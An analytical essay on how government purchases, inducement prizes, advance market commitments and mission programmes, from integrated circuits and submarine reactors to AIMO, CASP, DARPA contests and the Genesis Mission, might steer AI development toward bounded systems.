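The exact shares of integrated circuits bought by the military and NASA are uncertain. Electronics World put the military's share in 1964 at about 65%, a figure that may exclude NASA. FedTech repeats a claim that NASA alone was buying 60% of American integrated circuits by the mid-1960s, which looks too high. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the Apollo computer used 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each. That is $4 million to $6 million, while the whole industry sold about $140 million worth from 1962 to 1965. To reach 60%, NASA would have had to buy far more circuits for other projects than it did for Apollo.

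Purchasing seems to have mattered more to the integrated circuit than research funding. Each of the armed services had paid for its own approach to making electronics smaller, but none of these became the integrated circuit. Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed it outside those programmes, though the prospect of sales evidently mattered, since Texas Instruments had military customers in mind. The buyers had bounded goals, guiding a missile and landing on the Moon, but the component they paid to make cheap turned out to be useful in almost every machine.

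In 1980 the Pentagon, by then a small customer, tried again to steer chip-making by starting a programme to develop very fast circuits for weapons. Several commercial manufacturers declined to bid because the chips were so specialised and secrecy rules might have kept them out of civilian products. Intel stayed out and developed a chip with over a million transistors for the commercial market. By 1988 the military was fitting the programme's first chips to only one aircraft, the F-111D. The state had lost most of its influence over the industry's direction within about 20 years, largely because its first purchases had succeeded.

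### The submarine reactor

The other well-known case shows how long the effects of a purchase can last. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons so that the reaction continues. In the 1950s, the alternatives included gas-cooled reactors and reactors that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) argues that light water came to dominate, even though many considered it inferior, mainly because the US Navy had adopted and developed it early.

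The Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines. Its first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, went to sea in 1955 with a light-water reactor. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, the Navy's team and its contractor Westinghouse had a design to adapt, and the 60-megawatt station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began producing electricity in 1957. Other designs had to compete with light-water reactors, which already had trained engineers, suppliers and operating experience.

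Cowan's explanation relies on increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. This can trap buyers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first light-water plant costs $100 million, the first plant of a rival design would cost $80 million, and the cost of either design falls by 20% each time the number built doubles. After eight light-water plants, the next costs about $51 million. An electricity company choosing between $51 million and $80 million will pick light water. The rival would reach $51 million after four plants and be cheaper from then on, but no single company has a reason to pay for the first few.

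Not everyone agrees that the rival reactor designs would have been better, since nobody built them in comparable numbers. Either way, a buyer with the unusual need for a reactor that fits in a submarine had a lasting influence on an industry whose customers did not share that need.

This could encourage supporters of bounded AI, because a government could pay for the first few copies of a specialised system until it was cheap enough to compete. However, the Navy bought before any civilian market existed, while frontier developers already sell general-purpose models to many millions of users. Government orders for those models would increase those developers' lead.

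### What the US government buys from AI companies

The American government has recently bought mostly general-purpose models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI had received a contract with the same ceiling in June, and Google and xAI received theirs in July. The department wanted the companies to help it find military and administrative uses for AI agents. These contracts resemble the Air Force's open competitions more than a mission, because the companies already had the technology and looked for problems it could solve.

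Civilian agencies buy the same products. The law firm Wiley notes in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (Wiley Connect) that federal contractors have used Claude since 2024, and that the government's purchasing agency later added Anthropic to its list of approved vendors.

Federal buying rules issued in 2025 did little to favour bounded systems, because a company could follow them all and still pursue open-ended generality. In April, the White House budget office told agencies to prefer American AI, avoid depending on a single vendor, and prevent vendors from training public models on non-public government data without permission. In July, the president ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. That order is meant to influence how companies build their models, although a vendor can meet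 part of it by disclosing the instructions it gives a model.

Buyers have had some influence on the models themselves, not just on the conditions of their use. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies, developed with their feedback. These models refuse less often to work with classified material and are better at languages that matter to intelligence agencies. But they are still general-purpose models, so this is an example of customers adapting general AI rather than steering a company away from it.

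### The dispute over Claude

The largest public dispute over government AI purchasing was over how the military could use a model it already had. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the department said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose Anthropic objected to. So the disagreement was about who should have the power to rule those uses out.

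In March 2026, after talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work. The department relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains.

In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found one designation unlawful. She wrote that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also noted that the department had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department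 had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a security risk covered by that law.

Neither side proposed that Anthropic build something different. With a general-purpose model, the buyer's main choice is about permitted uses, because the same model can summarise a maintenance manual or search intercepted messages. A system that could only summarise manuals would need no clause about surveillance. Bounded systems could therefore avoid some disputes of this kind, but not all, because a government can also order a specialised system for surveillance or aiming weapons.

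The dispute is also some evidence that even a large customer can apply only limited pressure. Anthropic went to court over its two conditions even though it risked losing Pentagon business. A company that will not change its terms of use for a $200 million contract seems unlikely to change its research programme for one. However, Anthropic treated these conditions as a matter of principle and might be more willing to bargain over what it builds. The government's influence also depends heavily on its share of a frontier developer's revenue.

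### A specification for a bounded system

A government that wanted its purchases to favour bounded systems would have to write this into the specification. The safest way is to describe what the agency needs in enough detail that a specialised system has a natural advantage, without naming a kind of AI. Suppose that a national laboratory wants software to predict temperatures in a reactor core. Its specification might look like this, with invented figures:

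| Term | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Task | Predict temperature and pressure at fixed points in the core from a standard description of the design |
| Accuracy | Meet a set error limit on 500 unpublished cases, including 100 unlike the training data |
| Running cost | No more than $50,000 for a million predictions |
| Location | Run on the laboratory's own computers, without calling an outside model |
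| Data | No use of the laboratory's data to train any other system |
| Order | A five-year purchase from each of the best two systems that pass |

The running-cost limit of five cents per prediction probably favours a specialised system more than any other requirement does. A general-purpose model that cost 40 cents per prediction would fail, however accurate it was. The 100 unfamiliar cases guard against a weakness that specialised systems have shown with proteins and weather. The promised order gives firms a reason to invest before they are paid, and would become an advance market commitment if the laboratory also fixed the price. Buying from two suppliers follows the practice that spread knowledge of integrated circuits, and reduces dependence on one firm.

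The data term stops a developer from using the reactor data to improve a general model, but it does not improve the laboratory's predictions. Some firms would ask for a higher price to accept this term, or decline to bid.

Even this specification would leave a gap, because a frontier developer could use its large general model to help train a small reactor model, then deliver only the small one. The laboratory would get a bounded system, but the developer would have another reason to build general models. The laboratory could close the gap by requiring bidders to train the system without any general-purpose model. That would dictate the method, however, and few bidders could honestly comply because programmers now routinely use general-purpose models to write software.

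The same approach would not work for a reactor's licence application, which has no fixed form and no automatic score. If the specification were strict enough to exclude general-purpose models, the laboratory would probably get a worse product or no bids.

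## Prizes and purchase commitments

An agency offering an inducement prize or an advance market commitment describes a result and pays whoever delivers it, whereas under an ordinary contract it picks a supplier and pays for the work. Firms and universities decide whether to try for the prize or commitment, so its effect on the direction of research depends on which of them find it worthwhile.

### When it pays to enter

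A team gains from entering a prize contest if:

p × R + B > C + V

R is the reward and p is the team's chance of receiving it. B is the expected value of side benefits, such as publicity, scientific papers or a product to sell afterwards. C is the cost of the entry in wages and computing. V is the profit the same staff and computing would earn in their best other use.

Suppose a government offers $10 million for software that predicts temperatures in a reactor core. The table shows how three possible entrants might see the offer, with invented figures in millions of dollars.

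| Entrant | Chance of winning | Expected reward | Side benefits | Cost | Best other use | Gain from entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University team | 5% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Start-up | 15% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Frontier developer | 50% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 20.0 | −17.0 |

The university's students need a research topic anyway, and the start-up hopes a good result will attract investors. The frontier developer has the best chance of winning but would lose $17 million by entering, because it could instead earn $20 million by using its engineers and chips to improve a model it already sells to millions of people. The prize would have to exceed $44 million for the developer to gain by entering.

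However, the developer could enter more cheaply by adapting its existing general-purpose model. If two engineers could do this in a month, the developer might spend $0.2 million and give up only $0.5 million of other profit. Even with a 30% chance of winning, it would then gain $3.3 million on average. It would therefore enter with a general-purpose model, and almost nobody would stop working on general systems.

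Side benefits often matter more to prize entrants than the money. The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize is a private $10 million fund launched in 2023 to encourage open AI models that can reason mathematically. According to AIMO Prize's *The Progress Prize*, the top five teams in its first contest would share $253,952. ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* counted 1,161 teams, so the average team could expect about $219. Most must have entered to learn, to be noticed or for fun.

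Inventors also stay away from prizes when they have more valuable options. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of awards by Britain's Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, found that inventors of commercially valuable things typically patented them and skipped the prizes. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, so an inventor who entered had to give up the chance of a monopoly.

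### Medals for farm machinery

One of the longest records of prizes and their effects comes from English agriculture. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) studied the competitions of the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which attracted 15,032 inventions between 1839 and 1939. The society usually announced its prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the machines on working farms. At plough trials they measured how hard the horses had to pull. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a machine to bind sheaves of corn because no entry worked well enough. They awarded it a year later to the American inventor Cyrus McCormick for an improved machine.

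Brunt and his co-authors sorted the machines into 12 categories and, within each category, compared years with larger and smaller prizes. Doubling the prize money was associated with about 7% more entries, and each extra medal with about 12% more. On average, the money was only a third of the sale price of one machine, so inventors probably valued the medal as advertising.

The effect on invention is harder to establish, because the society might have offered prizes in categories that were already thriving. But between 1856 and 1872, it rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed timetable. In those years, a medal was associated with about 8% more patents in its category, and doubling the prize money with less than 1% more. Across the whole century, Brunt and colleagues found no significant effect on patents, so the evidence that prizes increased invention comes mainly from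 those 17 years.

They also tested for redirection by following inventors who appeared in the records more than once. Of the 454 people who entered repeatedly during the rotation years, 95 changed category, but the announcement of a prize did not detectably raise the odds of a change. The economists concluded that redirection could not explain the extra inventions. In the more cautious abstract of the journal version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), they allow that redirection explains part of the increase.

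If a prize creates new invention without taking it from elsewhere, that is good news for most purposes but discouraging for someone who wants to draw effort away from general AI. However, the test covered only movement within agriculture, so it would have missed a railway engineer who began working on steam ploughs. Some inventors may also have held back a finished machine until its category was next eligible for a prize, which would make the effect on patents look larger than it was.

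Modern contests show the same pattern of small rewards and large efforts. Brunt and his colleagues report that 26 teams together spent more than $100 million on the X-Prize for private spaceflight, which paid $10 million in 2004. Teams spent roughly $4 million each on average, and their average winnings were under $0.4 million.

### Driverless vehicles

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran its first driverless-vehicle race in March 2004, with a prize of $1 million. Fifteen vehicles started on a 142-mile desert course, and the best covered just over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize for a second race in 2005. Five vehicles finished the 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won. In 2007 the agency moved the contest to the streets of a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules. Six finished, and a team from Carnegie Mellon University won the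 first prize of $2 million.

The entrants were mainly universities, small firms and enthusiasts, as one would expect from the entry condition. Car makers mostly helped by lending vehicles and engineers. Google, which later led the field, did not enter. In 2009 it started the driverless-car project that became Waymo, and it hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. One entrant, the loudspeaker maker Velodyne, developed a spinning laser scanner that most of the 2007 finishers used.

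The contests therefore influenced a large company indirectly. They trained people and showed that the problem was easier than it had looked, which raised p for everyone who came later. But Google expanded its business to build cars without giving up other research, so this looks like an addition to its research. Better sensors and faster computers might also have brought companies into the field without a race. DARPA also gave some teams money in advance, paying 11 of those preparing for the 2007 contest up to $1 million each.

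The military goal fared worse than the civilian one. Congress wanted a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015, and the army fell far short.

### The contest that drew in DeepMind

CASP, the protein-structure contest that made AlphaFold famous, has run every two years since 1994 without a large cash prize. Its organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have measured but not yet published. Entrants receive only the order of each protein's amino acids and submit their predictions before the measured structures are published. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures.

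The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids placed within one, two, four and eight ångströms of their measured positions. A prediction that placed 40% of them within one ångström, 60% within two, 80% within four and all of them within eight would score 70. Through 2016, the best entrant's typical score on the hardest proteins never rose much above 40. AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor raised it to 87 in 2020.

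CASP, which tests predictions of protein structure, is the best example of a contest that attracted a developer of general AI to a bounded goal. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) already aimed to build general intelligence when it first entered in 2018. The company stood to gain a public victory on a score that biologists trusted, and the free archive of known structures kept its costs down. It also had less to lose by entering than a frontier developer would today, because when its protein team began work in 2016, it had few products to sell and was not competing to build chatbots.

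DeepMind continued its general research throughout, so CASP too seems to have added specialized work without replacing general research. A government could still copy CASP's method cheaply. For example, it could pay test facilities to measure temperatures and pressures in new reactor designs, withhold the results for six months, and invite anyone to predict them.

### Commitments to buy vaccines

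A prize pays for a solution whether or not anyone uses it, while an advance market commitment pays for each unit that buyers take, up to a limit. The commitment also protects a firm from being bargained down after it has paid for research and a factory, when it might accept any price above the cost of making one more unit.

The first large purchase commitment was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to a fund for it. Each participating firm promised to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, the fund paid the firm another $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of its supply. Each firm's share of the fund equaled the share it agreed to supply of the annual target of 200 million doses.

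A firm that promised 30 million doses a year, for instance, could claim 15% of the fund, or $225 million. It would also receive $1,050 million over ten years from selling 300 million doses at $3.50 each. Its average price would be $4.25 a dose, at a time when such a vaccine cost around $100 a dose in the United States.

GSK and Pfizer joined in 2010 even though they had far more profitable customers. They had already developed their vaccines for rich countries, so they needed only to recover the cost of making more. Sales to poor countries did little to reduce their other business, which kept V low. Michael Kremer, an economist who helped design the commitment, and two colleagues reported in 2020 that the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Nobody knows how many of those children would have received a vaccine anyway.

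Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, complained that donors had overpaid two rich companies for existing products. A cheaper vaccine from the Serum Institute of India did not qualify until about ten years after the commitment began. The commitment is therefore better evidence that guaranteed markets expand production than that they change what firms invent.

Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme, had to pay for invention as well. It began in May 2020 and combined research funding, factory space and advance orders. That July the government promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. Pfizer took no American research money, but Moderna, a much smaller company, received nearly $1 billion for development and an order worth about $1.5 billion. Regulators authorised both vaccines in December.

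Established drug companies had several reasons to take part besides the orders. American law shielded them from most lawsuits over side effects. They could expect to sell to other governments, and Pfizer's vaccine brought in about $37 billion in 2021. The pandemic had interrupted many trials of other drugs, so some staff had less to do. Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, could also prove a technique that it hoped to use against many other diseases.

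A large enough commitment could attract a frontier AI developer in the same way. If the company in the earlier example had a 50% chance of winning a $2 billion order, and half of the order would be profit, its expected reward would be $500 million instead of $5 million. A government could offer $10 million for each year in which the software let a reactor run at half of an agreed baseline cost, up to 200 reactor-years. Payment would then depend on the savings, although accountants would have to separate the software's effect from that of other changes at the plant.

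Such a sum would interest the developer, but it would not determine where the engineers came from. The developer might hire new people for the reactor work, just as the drug companies could use partners and contractors. Or it might win the order with its general-purpose model. Warp Speed also relied on an emergency in which every government wanted the same product at once, whereas cheaper reactors have fewer buyers and take much longer to build.

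### Rules that might keep general models out

A sponsor who wants a bounded prize to support specialised systems could set rules for how much computation entrants use, what they publish, how judges check results or how much the systems do on their own. Recent contests have tried each kind of rule, though mostly for other reasons.

The third AIMO contest gave each entry five hours on a single AI chip to answer 50 problems, far too little computation for the largest models. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, describes an entry built on gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had released for anyone to run. With no further training, the entry averaged 39.3 correct answers over 21 runs. Changing the instructions and settings did not reliably improve the score, whereas a smaller OpenAI model scored eight points lower. The team that won the previous contest had trained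 its own system on 540,000 problems and scored 34, though on a different set of contest problems.

The limit applied to running a model, not training it, so entrants could benefit from the enormous amount of computation a frontier developer had already used for training. A sponsor could try to cap training too, but would have to count the training of every model an entrant built on, and developers often keep those figures secret.

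Limits on computation also restrict which goals are achievable. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The system used about 4,800 hours of chip time on six problems, or about 800 hours per problem. The AIMO contest allowed six minutes per problem, although its entrants had to give only an answer, not a proof.

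AIMO required winners of its first contest to publish their code, method, data and model parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights). A frontier developer that did this with its best model would be giving away its main product, so the rule gives such developers a strong reason not to enter. Nitarach reports that commercial models solved all 50 problems from the second contest when given enough computing power, while the best open entry solved 34.

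A publication rule, however, affects who controls the technology more than how general it is, because open models can be just as general as closed ones. NVIDIA built its system by training a general-purpose model further on proofs, and it released the results. In June 2026 the AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest for three families of fully open models, all of which are general language models.

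DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used automatic verification. Entrants built systems to find and repair security flaws in open-source software. To prove that a flaw was real, a system had to supply an input that triggered it. A repair had to stop the fault without breaking the rest of the program. In the final, the seven teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software.

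This was a bounded goal with a good test, but finalists relied heavily on general-purpose models, which they combined with older bug-finding programs. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied models or computing, and gained publicity and potential customers without having to move their own researchers to the problem. A strict check establishes that an answer is right, regardless of what kind of system produced it.

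DARPA also required the systems to work without human help. Aguirre and Bengio would want the opposite rule, since they fear autonomy. A sponsor could ban autonomous action, but it would be difficult to check how an entrant's software behaved between submissions. It would be easier to accept only a fixed form of output, such as a temperature for each of 500 points in a reactor core, and to run the software offline.

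| Rule | What it tends to exclude | What can still win |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on computation | The largest models | Smaller general models |
| Publication of weights | Developers' best closed models | Open general models |
| Automatic verification | Wrong answers | Any system with correct answers |
| Fixed output, run offline | Agents that act during use | General models that only answer |

Together these rules would exclude more than any one alone, but a small general model could still satisfy all four. To exclude such a model, a sponsor would have to dictate the method, as in procurement.

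### Europe's reward for a general model

Governments also use contests to promote generality. The European Union launched its Frontier AI Grand Challenge in February 2026 to support what the European Commission called "general-purpose AI systems capable of adapting across domains". Under the terms in CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), the model must have at least 400 billion parameters, a modular design and open weights. Only companies established and controlled in the EU could lead a bid, and they needed experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters.

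The single winner would receive up to 2.5% of the computing time on the EU's shared supercomputers for a year. In June, the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model covering all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

Despite its name, the challenge resembles a grant more than an inducement prize, because the Commission chose a proposal and will supply the computing before the model exists. In a smaller, earlier EU contest, the Large AI Grand Challenge, four start-ups shared €1 million and 8 million hours of computing, according to LUMI, which hosted some of the work on its Finnish supercomputer.

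The 400-billion threshold measures a model's size, not its usefulness. A specialised model for designing reactors would fail the challenge however useful it was. European officials want a general model mainly to depend less on American and Chinese companies, but the award still devotes public computing power to the pursuit of generality.

A sponsor can pursue the same aim with a narrower test. In a private contest, ARC Prize (2025), entrants had to score 85% on a hidden set of puzzles within a limit on computation. The organisers listed accelerating the discovery of AGI among their goals. A clear test and a cap on computation therefore do not guarantee that a prize will lead away from open-ended AI.

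### Luck, lenient judges and unexpected solutions

Entrants can raise their score without improving their system by submitting it repeatedly. Nitarach calls each submission a lottery ticket, because the same program scored anywhere from 34 to 42 on the same 50 problems. It had about a 5.6% chance of reaching 42 in any one run. Over 42 independent runs, the chance of reaching 42 at least once would be 91%. If the same submission also had to reach 42 on a second hidden set of equal difficulty, the chance would fall to about 12%. AIMO's first contest had a similar rule for its largest prize, which required at least 47 correct answers on both a public and a private set.

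Automatic judges can also be too generous. Moshkov and colleagues had AI models grade NVIDIA's Olympiad proofs, and two separate sets of AI judges each gave a total of about 32 points, while the official human graders gave 30. Both sets overscored the same two problems, so adding more judges of the same kind would not have helped. With a cutoff of 31, a sponsor that relied on the AI judges would have paid for a failed entry.

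Some good solutions do not fit any category the sponsor planned for. The Royal Agricultural Society let its judges reward unexpected inventions, and they awarded 498 silver medals, though the published schedules had promised only 205. The society also rotated its prize categories in a fixed order. In 1868 it complained in its journal that a good machine might have to wait two years for its turn, and it later dropped the system.

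Even mathematics, which has the most exact tests of any field, has run into this problem. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. After Alpöge and Claude produced a computer-checked proof, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) said that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The institute acknowledged that it wrote its rules when computer-checked proofs were far less developed, but it stood by their principles, which include broad acceptance as well as correctness. It had wanted the prize to deepen human understanding, which a proof of 17 million lines does not immediately do.

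Judges with more discretion can correct for luck, generous graders and outdated rules, but entrants may then doubt they will be paid. John Harrison solved the problem of finding longitude at sea in the 1750s but waited until 1773 for part of the British government's £20,000 prize, after a bitter dispute over its conditions. If entrants for the $10 million reactor prize believed the sponsor would pay for a valid solution only half the time, the start-up's expected gain would fall from $1 million to $250,000. The university team would expect to lose $50,000 and would not enter.

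## Missions that governments have set for AI itself

Japan set a mission for AI itself in 1982 with its Fifth Generation project, and the United States followed in 1983 with DARPA's Strategic Computing. Both ended more than 30 years ago, so researchers can compare what officials planned with what happened. The Genesis Mission is only a year old, but it can show what a government does when capable general-purpose models already exist.

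### Japan's bet on logic machines

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry planned the Fifth Generation project to last ten years. Engineers divided earlier computers into four generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to very dense chips. The fifth generation was supposed to differ in its abilities, letting people talk to it in ordinary language and reasoning from a large store of knowledge.

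The planners set some exact targets. They wanted a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that got 90% of a text right, leaving people to correct the rest. They also wanted hardware that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, at least a thousand times more than existing machines. An inference is a single step of reasoning, such as concluding that a pump is unsafe because its pressure is above the limit. But the overall aim, a computer that could reason about any subject, was closer to open-ended generality than to a bounded goal.

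The planners also chose the method, logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. A computer can check many rules at once, so they expected hundreds of processors working in parallel to make reasoning fast. A new institute under the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi borrowed researchers from Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and other electronics companies. It designed its own processors, operating system and programming language.

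The ministry spent about ¥54 billion, or over $400 million at the 1992 exchange rate. By that year the institute had built five experimental parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, and reported peak speeds above 100 million inferences a second. It had therefore reached the lower end of its hardware target, but was still far from building a computer that could converse and translate.

The companies lent staff to the project but kept designing conventional computers, and the logic machines never found a market, partly because ordinary chips improved so quickly. If ordinary machines get 50% faster every year, a special machine that starts out five times as fast loses its lead in four years, and designing a replacement for a small market can easily take that long. Logic programming also relied on people to write the rules, and nobody found a practical way to write down everything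 a translator knows.

In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. Most of it ran only on the institute's own machines, so the ministry paid for two more years of work to adapt it to ordinary computers. The project also trained many researchers and had some narrow successes. In 1993, for example, researchers used one of its theorem provers to settle several open questions in algebra.

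A government that sets a mission for AI risks backing the wrong technology, and Japan's did so with the Fifth Generation project. Contrary to Mazzucato's advice, the planners fixed the method and left the problem vague, so when logic programming disappointed, the project had no specific goal, such as a cheaper translation service or a safer power station, to pursue by other means.

### Military goals as a route to general intelligence

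Japan's plans alarmed many Americans. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that the United States could lose its lead in computing. DARPA's leaders used this concern to win support for Strategic Computing, initially asking for $600 million over five years. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, in their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), put the extra spending at about $1 billion over ten years.

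DARPA chose three military applications: a vehicle that could drive itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Its planners chose them largely for the research they would force, although each looks like a bounded goal, with a named field and dated milestones. To follow a road, the vehicle had to interpret camera images as it moved. That required better computer vision, which needed faster parallel computers, which needed better chips. A program that could see or understand speech would be useful far beyond the army.

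DARPA's planners wanted bounded goals to advance general machine intelligence, rather than steer research away from it. A goal with a clear field, a deadline and a test can therefore serve either purpose.

In 1985 the self-driving vehicle covered about a kilometre of road at walking pace. Two years later it reached about 20 kilometres an hour, but it still made errors in shadows and changing light. DARPA stopped developing it in the late 1980s, before it produced anything the army could use. The pilot's assistant worked in simulators but never entered service. The naval work did somewhat better, since staff at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters used one of its programs to track which ships were ready and to suggest replacements.

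Firms were eager to work as contractors. DARPA's money helped new companies build parallel computers, including Thinking Machines, whose largest machine had 65,536 simple processors. Thinking Machines went bankrupt in 1994, after DARPA had shifted its focus from machine intelligence to fast computing in general. Firms that made specialized AI computers had already lost most of their market to cheaper ordinary workstations, much as happened in Japan.

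Roland and Shiman trace many of the programme's troubles to difficulty connecting its parts. The vehicle's builders needed vision software that was still in the laboratory, and the vision researchers needed computers that were still unfinished. The programme did train people and develop techniques. Carnegie Mellon University used some of the money to build self-driving vans, and a team from the university won DARPA's driverless race in 2007.

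Strategic Computing did not create general machine intelligence, so it is poor evidence that bounded goals always speed up its development. But DARPA was trying to develop abilities that hardly existed. A government that sets similar goals today can start with a rented general-purpose model, and the model's developer may improve it by studying where it fails.

### The order, the partners and the challenges

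President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), begins by placing the United States in a race for global dominance in AI. The mission therefore started from the same kind of concern as Strategic Computing, and its stated purpose was not to redirect frontier developers.

According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*, the order named six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors. It put the Department of Energy in charge, under the general leadership of the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. It also required the department to build an American Science and Security Platform, which would connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with other research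 resources.

In December the Department of Energy signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations that had either expressed interest in the mission or already had related projects with the department. The signatories listed in *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) include the frontier developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with chip makers, cloud companies and smaller firms that automate laboratories.

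The 26 challenges followed in February 2026. They range from fusion power and the electricity grid to nuclear weapons materials and the fundamental laws of physics. Only three of IFP's short summaries include a percentage or a multiple, those on reactors, the grid and paperwork at nuclear sites. A fourth challenge is to cut the response time to nuclear threats from days to hours.

Even numerical targets can be ambiguous. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) said that AI would improve the cost and reliability of electricity "by up to 10 percent", while IFP describes the same target as at least 10%. Under the department's wording, a 1% improvement would meet the target.

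The programme's clearest goal, which has little to do with AI, is to build a quantum computer that corrects its own errors and is good enough for scientific work. The news list on the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) page includes a $215 million effort to achieve this by 2028. The goal specifies a product and a date, and scientists could test the computer on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve.

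### What the government has spent

Officials and journalists quote overlapping figures for the Genesis Mission, some of which are requests or promises. The table shows the figures as of late November 2026.

| Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million | Building the platform | Awarded |
| $293 million | Teams working on the challenges | Amount offered in the 2026 competition |
| $159 million | 12 large projects | Selected in October |
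| $265 million | AI work at the department, civilian and nuclear | In a 2025 law; pays for some of the awards |
| $1.2 billion | New office for AI and quantum computing | Requested; both chambers of Congress rejected it |
| $467.8 million | Genesis work in three offices | Upper limit in a Senate draft for 2027 |
| Over $5 billion | Challenges at about 15 federal agencies | Pledged by the agencies |
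| $2.5 billion | Computing, model access and other support | Pledged by industry partners |

The competition for challenge teams offered small awards of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months and large awards of $6 million to $15 million for three years, according to slides from the Department of Energy. A team with a small award has to show in numbers whether its use of AI is likely to transform the research, and officials normally decide after six months whether it may compete for a large award. This is close to the staged funding that Mazzucato recommends.

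In July the Department of Energy selected 278 projects, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4. The $60 million Prometheus reactor award is four times the top of the range for large projects. In October the department added 12 large projects and six small ones. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) gives the first-year total as 297, although 278 and 18 add up to 296.

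The October projects appear to come from the same competition, but their $159 million cannot fit within the $293 million if every award counts in full. If every July project except Prometheus received a small award of the minimum size, those awards would total $138.5 million. Adding $3 million for the six small awards in October and the $159 million brings the total to $300.5 million, before counting the $60 million for Prometheus.

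The sums do fit if the $293 million covers only the first year of the three-year awards. If the same is true of the July projects, Prometheus and the 12 large projects would need a third of their money, or $73 million, in the first year. The 283 small awards would cost between $142 million and $212 million, bringing the total to between $215 million and $285 million. Most likely, then, part of the $159 million belongs to the earlier sum and the rest depends on future budgets.

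Congress has not yet provided those budgets. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported on November 23 that the department was operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary measure that expires on December 11. The $467.8 million in the draft bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released on November 12 is under 40% of the $1.2 billion the White House requested for the new office, though the two figures do not cover exactly the same work. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson it was "limited by funding".

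According to IFP, most of the money awarded so far came from the department's regular budget. Some had previously supported ongoing work under the Office of Science, which spends around $8 billion a year, and some came from the national laboratories' discretionary research funds. Many of the 26 challenges also grew out of projects the laboratories were already running, so some of the mission is existing research under a new name.

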